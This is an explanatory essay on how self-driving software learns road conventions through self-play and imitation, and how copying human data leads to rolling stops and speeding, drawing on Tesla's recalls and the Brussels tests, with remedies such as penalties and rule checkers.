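Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) showed in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* that this can produce orderly traffic. They rewarded simulated cars for reaching their destinations quickly without collisions, and gave them no rules of the road. At an intersection, the cars learned to yield to whichever had arrived first about 85% of the time. They also formed lanes and stopped at signals. These habits were stronger in dense traffic and when the cars' sensors were unreliable, because a car that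 misses part of the scene is safer if the others are predictable, while one that can see everything can dart through gaps. Lanes became clearer when the sensors lost a quarter or half of their readings, but when they lost three quarters, the cars no longer learned properly.

Simulated cars that drive in an orderly way with each other would not necessarily fit in with people. On a simulated one-way highway, the faster cars settled in the right-hand lane. That keeps traffic moving just as well as the opposite arrangement, but in the United States and mainland Europe slower traffic keeps right. Similarly, the cars saw each traffic signal state only as a number, and Pal and colleagues had to watch each trained group to work out which number it treated as red.

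Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple took self-play much further in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). They trained driving software on 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving, which they count as 9,500 years of experience, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. When set to drive cautiously, the software averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents in simulation. The cars learned to take turns where lanes merged, although the reward had no term for this. The researchers did supply other rules through the reward, which gave credit for following the lane and penalized running red lights and stop signs.

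Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, left one of those rules out. They trained cars in a similar way on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, but didn't penalize crossing the lines where side-road drivers must yield. Then they staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, timed so that the two would crash if neither changed speed. None of them crashed, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of the encounters, even though the side-road car was supposed to yield. Hiding the lines from the software changed who yielded in only one encounter. The cars evidently settled who went first in some other way, perhaps from their speeds and positions, and made almost no use of the markings.

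Behavior at crosswalks was just as hard to predict. The car stopped in 39% of tests when a pedestrian was waiting at the curb. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car passed behind them 71% of the time and in front of them 15% of the time. Passing behind a moving pedestrian avoids a collision, but it would unsettle anyone who expects cars to stop.

The Tartu software also got stuck in a situation much like the narrowing. In another simulator, CARLA, it sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved. CARLA's own cars follow fixed rules, so they had never learned to resolve such a standoff with it.

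### A few observations to pick the convention

Both problems arise because self-play looks for any equilibrium, but a town already has a particular one. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) demonstrated this by training the same software 20 times. Ten simulated cars moved around a grid, gaining 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting each other. Some runs ended with everyone driving on the left and others with everyone on the right. Cars scored well with the partners they had trained with, but a car from a left-driving run did badly among nine from a right-driving run. Developers could not have predicted this from the training scores, since both conventions earned high rewards.

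Their remedy was to add a second goal to training:

objective = self-play reward + λ × Σ log p(observed action)

The sum runs over a small set of recorded actions from the group that the car will join, p is the probability that the software would take each of those actions, and λ sets how much the recorded actions count. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten cars, were enough for the software to learn to drive on the group's side of the road. Behavior cloning on the same twenty observations did not produce a competent driver.

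A few recordings can be enough because they only have to tip self-play toward one of the outcomes it could reach anyway, not teach the car to drive. At the narrowing, uphill cars do best to go if downhill cars go less than 2/7 of the time, and otherwise do best to wait. Suppose downhill cars begin training by going 40% of the time. Uphill cars learn to wait, downhill cars learn that they can always go, and this becomes the convention. If a few recordings of downhill cars waiting lower the starting rate to 20%, the same process ends with uphill cars going first. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes the effect as enlarging the "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which training reaches the desired convention.

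The observations can also lead to conventions that self-play rarely finds. In a hunting game where two players earn most by trusting each other, Lerer and Peysakhovich's software never learned to cooperate through self-play, but it often did when given a moderate number of observations of cooperating players. The method assumes that the group has a stable convention. The observations would conflict on a street where half the drivers give priority to uphill cars and half to whoever arrives first.

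Researchers have since tried this with real recordings. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) covered only 200 traffic scenes, and its simulator took five days to generate 140 million steps of experience. The 2026 study by Cornelisse and colleagues used 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

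They first trained a small network by behavior cloning on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving. This network, the anchor, drives poorly, but it has a rough idea of what people do. The main software then learned by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, plus a penalty for departing from the anchor:

penalty = λ × average of Σ q(action) × log [q(action) / p(action)]

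Here q is the probability that the anchor takes an action, and p is the probability that the new software does. The sum runs over the possible actions, and the average is over the situations the new software gets into. Suppose the anchor would wait at the narrowing 90% of the time. Before it is multiplied by λ, the penalty is 0 if the new software also waits 90% of the time, 0.37 if it waits half the time and 1.76 if it waits 10% of the time. A penalty like this can decide between the two orders when they earn about the same reward, but the loss of reward can outweigh it when copying the anchor would cause a crash.

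| Method | Recorded driving used | Collisions among copies of itself | Collisions it caused among recorded road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| Self-play | None | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% |
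| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% |

When self-play was anchored to half an hour of driving data, the car caused collisions at a third of the rate it did under pure self-play, and more data hardly helped. The remaining collisions were also milder, with 2% changing a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23% without the anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues saw the anchored cars leave longer gaps, yield at intersections and avoid cutting in.

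It's less clear how much of this comes from learning conventions. The anchored cars took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for pure self-play, and a slower car would probably cause fewer and gentler collisions even if it had learned no local conventions. The anchored cars also left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6%. The recorded road users couldn't react. A recorded driver who waited will wait again even if the car has stopped to let them through, so the test can't show whether the car can recognize an offer to yield or make one.

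The half hour also came only from Waymo's own recording vehicles, which may not follow local customs as residents do. Half an hour contains thousands of examples of keeping right and following at a normal distance, but perhaps no early left turns. An engineer needs more data to learn customs that come up less often. For a custom like the Pittsburgh turn, an hour of video from one busy traffic light might be more useful than a week of ordinary driving.

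Researchers disagree about how closely self-play should follow human behavior. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a much larger anchor, an imitation model trained on the whole Waymo dataset, because cars that only maximize a reward may behave unpredictably around people. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that Cornelisse and Vinitsky's approach ties a car to the recorded driving instead of letting it explore beyond it. That is a drawback for avoiding crashes, since people aren't the best possible drivers, but a car has to stay close to what people do if it is to learn who goes first at a narrowing.

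An anchor reinforces bad habits as well as conventions. Cornelisse and colleagues' reward has no term for stop signs. If the recorded drivers roll through them, the penalty pushes the car to do the same, and nothing discourages this unless a collision follows.

### Moving to another city

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a network by behavior cloning on recordings from Boston. It reached its destination in 56% of simulated Boston scenes but only 42% of scenes in Singapore, where people drive on the left. A network trained on Singapore recordings reached its destination in 55% of Singapore scenes but only 37% of Boston scenes.

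Some of the failures clearly came from following the wrong convention. In one Boston scene, a car with the Singapore network drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. But when Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept to the right, the Boston network's success rose only from 42% to 44%. Cars left the road in 36% of all Singapore scenes, ran out of time in about 20% and collided in only 4%. Most of the failures seem to have come from poor steering on roads with a different shape, such as Singapore's narrower lanes. An engineer who saw only the drop in success could easily blame local customs instead.

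Wang and colleagues then let the Boston network practice by self-play on the Singapore map, using the original network as an anchor and no recordings of driving in Singapore. Its success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on how much they favored success over resemblance to human driving. The cars could learn to keep left because the map includes the direction of traffic. Adding 3,200 recorded Singapore scenes improved the results only slightly.

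This may not mean that a map can replace local observation, because in the main tests the same software controlled every moving car. The cars were coordinating with copies of themselves, which self-play is good at. Wang and colleagues also mixed cars from five separate training runs, and success barely changed, so the runs hadn't developed incompatible private conventions like those on Lerer and Peysakhovich's grid. But all five had learned from the same map and source city, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would agree with a taxi driver in Singapore. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that local driving culture is hard to capture in a map.

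Pittsburgh was one of their other target cities, and the software improved there by about as much. But a lane map of Pittsburgh doesn't show whether drivers let the first car turning left go ahead of them. To find out whether a car has learned that custom, an engineer would have to stage the encounter, as Sisask and colleagues did in Tartu, and check whether the cars go in the same order as in recordings from the same junctions. Counting crashes would not be enough, because the Tartu cars had none and still gave way in the wrong order more than half the time.

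## When typical driving is unsafe: speeding and rolling stops

A car that learns from recordings of human driving to wait for uphill traffic at a narrowing can also learn from the same recordings to speed or roll through stop signs. To prevent this, developers need to know where a fault came from, because a car can also speed for reasons unrelated to the people it learned from.

### How cloning absorbs a violation

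Behavior cloning makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study led by Waymo researchers, write the quantity to maximize as

average of log π(action | situation)

Here π is the probability that the network assigns to the driver's action, and the average runs over all recorded moments. The formula has no term for whether the action was legal or safe. Lu and colleagues assume that the recorded driver is an expert who drives optimally. That assumption is reasonable for staying in a lane, but not for stopping at a sign that most drivers roll through.

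A hypothetical dataset contains 10,000 clips of drivers reaching a stop sign. Real drivers do seem more likely to stop when somebody is in the way.

| Junction | Clips | Full stops | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 8,000 | 500 | 6% |
| Busy | 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% |

If p is the probability that the network stops fully at an empty junction, its average score on those clips is

0.0625 × log p + 0.9375 × log(1 − p)

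The network's average log-likelihood per clip is highest, at −0.23, when it gives a full stop a probability of 6.25%, the share of full stops in the clips. A network that stopped fully 99% of the time would score −4.32, so training would push it toward rolling stops. At busy junctions, the same calculation gives a full-stop probability of 75%.

The car's behavior then depends on how it uses these probabilities. If it picks actions at random in proportion to them, it stops fully at 6% of empty junctions and 75% of busy ones. If it always takes the most probable action, it always stops fully at busy junctions, where only a minority of drivers break the rule, and never at empty ones, where the majority do.

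Some networks output a single averaged speed. If the rolling drivers cross the line at 8 km/h, such a network would enter a busy junction at 2 km/h, which none of the drivers did. Lu and colleagues' cloned network avoids this by giving a separate probability to each of 217 combinations of steering and acceleration.

More clips of the same kind would not help. With a million of them, the network would just match the 6% more exactly.

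Keeping only the full stops would leave few clips of empty junctions, where the network most needs to unlearn rolling stops. Of the 2,000 remaining clips, 500 would show an empty junction. The share of empty junctions would fall from 80% to 25%, although the car will still mostly encounter empty ones. If 1% of the empty-junction clips show a sign half hidden by a tree, their number would fall from 80 to about 5. Developers can count each empty-junction clip 12 times to restore the original balance, but the network would still train on only about five different clips of half-hidden signs.

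The network may also learn the wrong reason for stopping from the remaining clips. Many drivers at the busy junctions stopped because a car was crossing, and would have done so without the sign. Since three quarters of the full stops now come from busy junctions, the network may learn to respond mainly to the crossing car. Lu and colleagues list misleading correlations of this kind among the weaknesses of cloning. Even the 500 drivers who stopped at an empty junction may not all have been obeying the sign, since some may have stopped for another reason, such as to check a map.

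### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's cars rolled through stop signs before the company had a network that learned to drive from video. Engineers programmed a "rolling stop" function into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. Tesla released the function to a small group of early users in a software update on October 20, 2020.

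Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists seven conditions for a rolling stop:

- The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was traveling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
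- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the intersection had a limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop. To a bystander, its behavior would look much like that of the cloned policy in the example, which also rolls through when the junction is empty and usually stops when it's busy. Footage of the car would not show whether an engineer wrote the rule or a network learned it from drivers.

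In October 2021, Tesla let drivers choose from three profiles, "chill", "average" and "assertive", and the last two included rolling stops. In Streetsblog's *Why Tesla Can Program Its Cars to Break Road Safety Laws*, Phil Koopman, who studies automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to rolling stops even at empty junctions. He argued that a car can only yield to people it detects, that somebody may step out from behind a bush, and that software still in testing has defects. At 9 km/h, a car that takes one second to react travels about 3 meters before it stops.

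Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022, and on January 20 it decided to recall all 53,822 cars that had the software. An update in February disabled the function. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries connected with it, and Insurance Journal (2022) quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as writing that "there were no safety issues". Fifteen months without a known crash is some evidence for this view. But drivers were supervising the cars, few drivers had the function at first, and Tesla did not say how many rolling stops the cars had made.

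The recall document describes the danger as a higher risk of collision, not as a breach of traffic law. The reason, on Koopman's account of American regulation, is that stop signs fall under state law, while NHTSA is responsible for vehicle safety and can't enforce state traffic rules.

Tesla could disable the function with one update because it was a separate piece of code. But incomplete stops continued. In February 2023, the company recalled 362,758 cars, partly because of failures to stop completely and to follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). Most of the cars' software was still handwritten, so these failures are not good evidence that it copied human drivers' habits either.

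By then, Tesla was developing a network that learned from its customers' driving. The network had analyzed 10 million frames of video by early 2023, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk (quoted in Greenspun, 2023). Human labelers graded the clips, and Tesla trained the network only on situations that the driver had handled well. Musk told the labelers to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

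That August, Musk livestreamed a drive with version 12 of the software. According to InsideEVs, he said it had no line of code to make it stop at a stop sign. The version that customers later received replaced more than 300,000 lines of code with a single network trained on millions of clips, according to the release notes that Teslarati quotes. This time there was no rolling-stop function to switch off. If drivers in the training clips rolled through stop signs, the network would learn the same behavior for which the company had just recalled cars.

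### How many drivers stop and how many speed

During the livestream, Musk said that barely 5% of drivers stop completely at stop signs. A colleague in the car corrected this to 0.5%, as Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports. Both men cited the figure as an example of how regulation affects the software's development. If only one stop in 200 is a full one, Tesla would need to search two million ordinary clips to find 10,000 full stops, so it would have to select them deliberately or find another way to train the car to stop.

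The figure could also have a much less dramatic meaning. Notebookcheck describes it as the share of drivers who stop completely at all stop signs. A driver who stops fully at 59% of signs, independently each time, has about a 0.5% chance of stopping fully at ten in a row. So hardly anyone may always stop, even though more than half of all stops are complete. That would leave far more usable clips than the first reading would. Neither man explained how Tesla had measured the figure.

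In *Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tavassoli, Cymbalist and colleagues (2019) measured speeds and stopping times as people drove set routes through Los Angeles in instrumented cars. They found clear evidence that many of the drivers made rolling stops, known locally as "California rolls". The drivers were in an eye-tracking study, so if anything they probably drove more carefully than usual.

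Tavassoli and colleagues suggest two uses for such data. One is to predict what human drivers will do at a stop sign, which an automated car needs to do even if it always stops fully itself. The other is to make automated cars drive more like people, partly to avoid being hit from behind. A driver following a car to a stop sign may expect it to roll through, and may not brake in time if it stops completely. This is a better reason to copy the habit than the fact that it is common, but it applies only when another car is close behind. Even then, an automated car could brake earlier and more gently to warn the driver behind, and still stop completely.

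Speeding can be just as common. On Toronto's 30 km/h streets, 71% of cars exceeded the limit after the speed cameras were turned off. A network that learned from those cars would usually speed too. Training it only on the 29% that obeyed the limit would be a poor remedy, because some of those drivers were probably stuck behind a slower car. The network would then get many examples of drivers following another car at 30 km/h and few of drivers choosing that speed on an open road.

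### 44 km/h in Brussels

In July 2026, the Belgian group Johanna.be, which campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD in low-speed zones. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), the tests took three days and covered about 400 km. The car exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches in Brussels, averaging 44 km/h on those stretches and more where traffic flowed freely. In 20 km/h residential zones, it exceeded the limit in 42% of cases.

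The difference between 30 and 44 km/h matters a great deal if someone steps into the road. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the stopping distance in meters is

v × 1 + v² / (2 × 7)

with v in meters per second. From 30 km/h this gives 8.3 + 5.0 = 13.3 meters, and from 44 km/h it gives 12.2 + 10.7 = 22.9 meters. If a child steps out 14 meters ahead, the car doing 30 stops just short. The car doing 44 has barely begun to brake and hits the child at about 40 km/h. johanna.be cites the World Health Organization for the estimate that a pedestrian is nearly six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30.

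Software may react faster than a person. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a car would stop from 30 km/h in 6.6 meters. From 44 km/h it would need 13.1 meters, about as far as a human driver needs from 30. Driving at 44 would therefore give up the whole safety advantage of the car's quicker reactions, which is an objection to the argument that such a car can safely go faster than people are allowed to.

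The test does not prove that the car learned to speed from human drivers. In many zones the car recognized the 30 sign and then displayed a limit of 50. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, reports that the car displayed a wrong limit in 90% of zones. If this figure and the 55% for speeding count the same stretches, the car both sped and displayed a wrong limit on at least 45% of all stretches, which is more than four fifths of those where it sped. If the car treats 50 as the limit, driving at 44 is within that limit even though it exceeds the posted 30.

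The wrong limit may have come from outdated map data or a software default. Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30* explains that 30 km/h is the general rule in the city, and that limits of 50 or 70 apply only on certain major roads. Software that defaults to 50 on city streets would be wrong on most streets in Brussels.

Still, the displayed limit may not have determined the car's speed. A network that drives from camera images could produce a speed of 44 because the street looks like streets where people drive at 44, while separate software displays the limit. Tesla may also have intended the car to exceed the limit, since it has asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected limit to suit the surrounding traffic.

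A good first check would be the car's speed in the roughly 10% of zones where the display was right. If the car did 30 there on open road and 44 elsewhere, the wrong limit is the more likely cause. A more convincing test would be to correct the limit in the software and drive the same streets again in similar traffic. If the car still did 44, a copied habit or a deliberate setting would be more likely.

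A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which approved FSD, defended it as "a learning system" that adapts as it processes new information, and stressed that the driver remains fully responsible. Whether new information would help depends on why the car drove at 44. It could fix a wrong map, but if the car learned that speed from human drivers, more recordings of people doing 44 in Brussels would only reinforce the behavior.

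The car also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids it, and the supervising driver had to abort the maneuver several times. The car did not display the correct speed limit on any of the six cycle streets in the test. Passing a cyclist with enough room is normal and legal on most other streets, so a network could have learned to do it from careful drivers. If so, grading the original clips more strictly would not fix the mistake, because the driving in them was good for the streets where it was recorded. In the same tests, the car was cautious around pedestrians and cyclists and often yielded before it had to.

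### Faults that nobody demonstrated

Some faults clearly aren't copied from human drivers. In University of Queensland (2026), a researcher who used a Tesla with FSD for 100 days reports that the car began weaving from side to side almost every time it approached a small bridge that most drivers cross without thinking about it. The researcher suspects that the software misread road markings and layouts that people find easy to read. The drivers in the training clips are very unlikely to have weaved at such bridges.

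Running red lights is a more dangerous example and harder to classify. In 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes in which cars using FSD had entered intersections against a red light. In at least some of these incidents, the car apparently stopped completely and then drove on while the light was still red. Several happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about that intersection contributed to the error. The cars were probably not copying a human habit, because few people stop at a red light and then knowingly drive straight across. But drivers do stop and then go at stop signs, and many American drivers stop at a red light and then legally turn right. The network may have learned one of these sequences correctly and used it in the wrong situation.

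Comparing the car with human drivers at the same places can help separate faults it copied from errors of its own. A copied habit should vary from place to place as the drivers' habit does. In the stop-sign example, the car would roll through often at empty junctions and less often at busy ones. The weaving appears at a bridge where human drivers have no trouble, which suggests that it is the learner's own error.

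Changing the training data provides a better test. If developers remove the clips with rolling stops and the car starts stopping fully, it had probably copied the habit. If it still rolls, the cause is more likely elsewhere, perhaps in how it detects signs or controls the brakes. Adding more clips of ordinary driving should reduce errors that come from lack of experience, but it should also make the car copy drivers' habits more faithfully. Improvement with more data therefore doesn't mean that the rolling stops will go away.

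### Choosing which driving to copy

Tesla's grading of clips can remove bad driving before the network trains on it, but the outcome depends on the graders' standard. Uber's star ratings come from passengers, who mostly notice whether a ride was smooth and prompt. A passenger in a hurry may well give five stars to a driver who rolls through an empty junction. In the survey work by Steinbach and colleagues, people who watched videos rarely said a car was speeding if it kept pace with traffic. Graders who judge by feel would probably accept both rolling stops and speeding, so they need explicit instructions to check the car's speed at the stop line and against the posted limit.

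Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting European approval, describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans" and counts following traffic rules among the "natural emergent properties" of this learning. In the stop-sign example, the network would obey the sign only to the extent that someone had selected for obedience.

Developers could also select drivers instead of clips, and train only on people who reliably obey the law. This keeps those people's driving in hard situations as well as easy ones. But if only 0.5% of drivers stop fully at every sign, developers would have to discard 199 out of every 200. The few who remain may be unusual in other ways, such as hesitating at merges, and the network would copy that too.

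Lu and colleagues' results show how much selecting driving data can help and when it starts to hurt. From more than 100,000 miles of San Francisco driving, cut into ten-second segments, they selected segments by difficulty, meaning how likely a planning program was to have a collision or near miss in the same scene. They did not select by whether the driver had obeyed the law. Their tests counted a collision or leaving the road as a failure.

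| Training clips for the cloned network | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 6.4 million | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| Hardest 10% (400,000) | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Hardest 1% (40,000) | 7.7% | 6.9% |

Training on the hardest tenth of the clips worked better than training on all of them, even for ordinary scenes. When Lu and colleagues kept only the hardest hundredth, the network did worse than with the hardest tenth, and in ordinary scenes it failed more often than the network trained on all the clips. In the example, a filter for full stops at empty junctions would keep 6% of the clips from those junctions, or perhaps far fewer on real roads, so it could easily have the same problem.

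### Penalizing what the recordings contain

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used in self-play, gives developers another option. Lu and colleagues combined it with cloning by maximizing a sum much like Lerer and Peysakhovich's:

expected total reward + λ × average of log π(action | situation)

Here λ is again the weight of imitation. The reward covered only two dangers. The car lost points for coming within a meter of another road user, with a larger penalty the closer it got, and for driving near or beyond the edge of the road. The imitation term covered everything else about good driving, because nobody has a satisfactory formula for it. The table shows the results when all methods trained on the hardest tenth of the clips.

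| Method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation-only methods. It had no such advantage across all scenes, and it made less progress along the route. Reinforcement learning alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration, so the recordings were clearly useful.

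None of this eliminates rolling stops. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their car gets no reward for following traffic rules and learns that behavior from imitation. Rolling through an empty junction carries no penalty, so the imitation term determines what the car does, and in the stop-sign example the car rolls 94% of the time. The test would count each of those rolls as a success, since the car hits nothing and stays on the road.

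The developers could add a penalty for rolling, but the imitation term would resist it. Using the empty-junction clips, suppose that each roll costs c points. Leaving out everything else in the reward, training would then maximize

−c × (1 − p) + λ × [0.0625 × log p + 0.9375 × log(1 − p)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives the penalty needed for any rate of full stops:

c / λ = 0.9375 / (1 − p) − 0.0625 / p

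| Full stops at empty junctions | Penalty needed, as a multiple of λ |
|---|---|
| 6% | 0 |
| 50% | 1.75 |
| 90% | 9.3 |
| 99% | 94 |

A modest penalty for rolling through gets the car to stop half the time, but getting the last few percent takes a much larger one, because the imitation term heavily punishes the network for giving a low probability to something that 7,500 recorded drivers did. Developers would do better to remove this conflict. They could keep the rolling-stop clips for steering and lane position, but leave out the last seconds before the line and use the penalty to train the car to stop.

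The simulator can also discourage lawful driving. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the other road users replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. If the recorded driver rolled through a stop sign with another car close behind, and the learner stops fully instead, the replayed car may drive into it. The learner then loses points for a collision that a real driver behind it would probably have avoided. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined method, and in 15 of them another road user had run into the car after it departed from the recording. They suggest using simulated traffic that reacts. Without it, a car could learn to roll through stop signs even from a reward meant only to prevent crashes.

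Self-play provides traffic that reacts, but developers still have to write the stop-sign rule into the reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues included this rule, but Cornelisse and colleagues did not. Developers who penalize rolling stops also have to give the car a reason to set off again, or the car could avoid the penalty by never entering the junction. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the car drive much farther with little loss of safety, while a large one made it less safe.

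### Checking the plan against a rule

A third remedy leaves the network unchanged and checks its plans. A separate program tests each plan against written rules before the car follows it, for example that the speed must reach zero before the stop line. If the plan fails, the program replaces it with one that brakes, even if the network gives rolling a probability of 94%.

In *Article 39*, Tesla argues that its system is incompatible with traditional rules-based regulation because it chooses its path by "continuous probabilistic optimization". Engineers can't point to a line in such a network that makes the car stop, but a checker can test the planned path against the rules regardless of how the network produced it. Lu and colleagues consider their own learned driver compatible with a rule-based fallback.

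Another Tesla function is an example of strict rules in practice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Tesla’s Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, drove a Model Y through intersections in four Wisconsin cities. At a stop sign, the car stops completely at the line and goes straight on only after the driver taps the accelerator. It also slows for a green light when there is no car ahead, and stops if the driver does not give permission to continue. The function doesn't roll through stop signs, but a car that stops at green lights will annoy the drivers behind it and may get hit. A narrower rule that applied only to stop signs would avoid most of these problems.

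Rules can also permit the wrong thing. Tesla's original rolling stop was itself a rule, with seven conditions that the software checked every time.

A checker needs correct information too. If it had held the car in Brussels to the displayed limit of 50, it would have allowed 44 on all of those streets. Since the car had often recognized the 30 sign before displaying 50, the checker could use the lower of the two limits until something confirmed the higher one. The car would then sometimes drive too slowly on a main road because its camera had read a sign meant for a side street.

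## Choosing between the law, the traffic and the passenger

Someone has to decide which rules a plan-checking program should enforce. On the 30 km/h street where most drivers do 44, the car could obey the law at 30, match the traffic at 44, or do the 55 that a late passenger may want. Even a complete explanation of why people do 44 there would not determine which speed the car should choose, because explaining their behavior does not justify copying it.

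### Four policies for the same street

The car could obey the written rule whatever the other drivers do. Speeding mostly endangers people outside the car. Pedestrians can't choose the car's settings, but they can vote for the people who set the speed limit. The limit is also public, so anyone with a radar gun can check whether the car complies. On a street with no room to pass, one car that keeps to the limit also forces everyone behind it to do so. If 5% of drivers keep to the limit, a line of 20 cars has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one of them. Some of the drivers behind will tailgate and honk, though, and a car that obeys every rule will still get stuck behind the broken-down truck because it won't cross the solid line.

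The car could match the traffic instead. On a highway where everyone else does 110, a car doing 80 forces other drivers to brake or change lanes, and each of those maneuvers can go wrong. Where a sign is missing or the map is out of date, the speed of the other cars may also be the best clue to the real limit. But if most cars copy the average speed around them, the few drivers who still choose their own speed end up setting everyone's speed, and they may be people who like to go fast.

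A third policy is to obey the rule except in listed circumstances. Legislators write rules for ordinary situations, and sensible drivers break them in unusual ones. Publishing the list lets other people dispute each exception before a car acts on it. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, defends the rolling stop as such an exception in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* (2022). Templeton argues that rolling through a deserted junction is safe, since many countries with better safety records than the United States rarely use stop signs and rely on yield signs and roundabouts. Templeton adds that a car can stop in 1.1 feet at the speeds involved.

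That distance leaves out the time the car takes to react. The comparison between countries is also weaker than it looks, because engineers have usually checked that drivers can see far enough along the other road before putting up a yield sign, while an American stop sign may stand where drivers can't. One commenter replied that if the authorities had wanted cars to roll through, they would have put up a yield sign. This seems right, though incomplete. If stop signs are unnecessary at many junctions, a city can replace them, which also benefits human drivers.

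Finally, the car could leave the choice to the person supervising it. That person may know things the car doesn't, such as that the displayed limit is wrong or that someone on board needs a hospital. A court can also punish a person, which keeps responsibility clear. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* points out that drivers can already set ordinary cruise control above the limit.

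But someone who tells a car to exceed every limit by 20% makes one decision, which the car then applies on hundreds of streets, including some where the same person would have slowed down. A commenter on Templeton's post quotes Koopman making a similar objection to the rolling stop, that a system should not decide to break the law on a driver's behalf without asking for approval each time.

### Is it safer to match the traffic?

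Much of the case for matching traffic goes back to *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle*, which David Solomon of the US Bureau of Public Roads published in 1964. Solomon compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers in crashes with those of 290,000 other drivers on 600 miles of rural highway. The crash rate was lowest for cars going slightly faster than average and rose steeply for cars going much faster or much slower, so a graph of the results looks like a U.

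There is a plausible mechanism. Suppose the next lane carries 10 cars per kilometer, all doing 50 km/h. The number of cars that pass a slower car on each kilometer it travels is

10 × (50 − v) / v

where v is the slower car's speed in km/h. At 45 km/h, about one car passes it per kilometer. At 30 km/h, nearly seven do. If every pass carries a small risk, driving slowly adds up those risks. The formula needs a lane to pass in, however. On a narrow city street the other cars have to queue, and the differences in speed largely disappear.

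Critics found several problems with the U-shaped curve. Solomon had to rely on reports of how fast cars were going before they crashed, and White and Nelson showed in 1970 that errors in such estimates can exaggerate the curve. If a witness reports that a car going the average speed was going far slower, it is counted as a slow car in a crash. Few cars on the road go that slowly, so these errors can make slow driving look more dangerous than it is. Many cars in crashes were also slow because they were turning. When West and Dunn left turning vehicles out of a similar study in 1971, much of the extra risk of driving slowly disappeared.

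Kloeden, McLean and colleagues avoided some of these problems in a 1997 study in Adelaide. They used physical evidence to reconstruct the speeds of 151 cars that had crashed in 60 km/h zones, and compared them with the speeds of 604 cars that passed the same places at the same time of day without crashing. The risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above 60. They found no clear increase for cars below the average speed, though with 151 crashes they could have missed a small one. City streets differ from the highways that Solomon studied, but Adelaide's are more like the 30 km/h street in Brussels.

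Higher speeds also make the crashes that happen worse, as Solomon found too. Researchers often summarize the overall effect with a power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson developed:

fatal crashes after / fatal crashes before = (average speed after / average speed before)ⁿ

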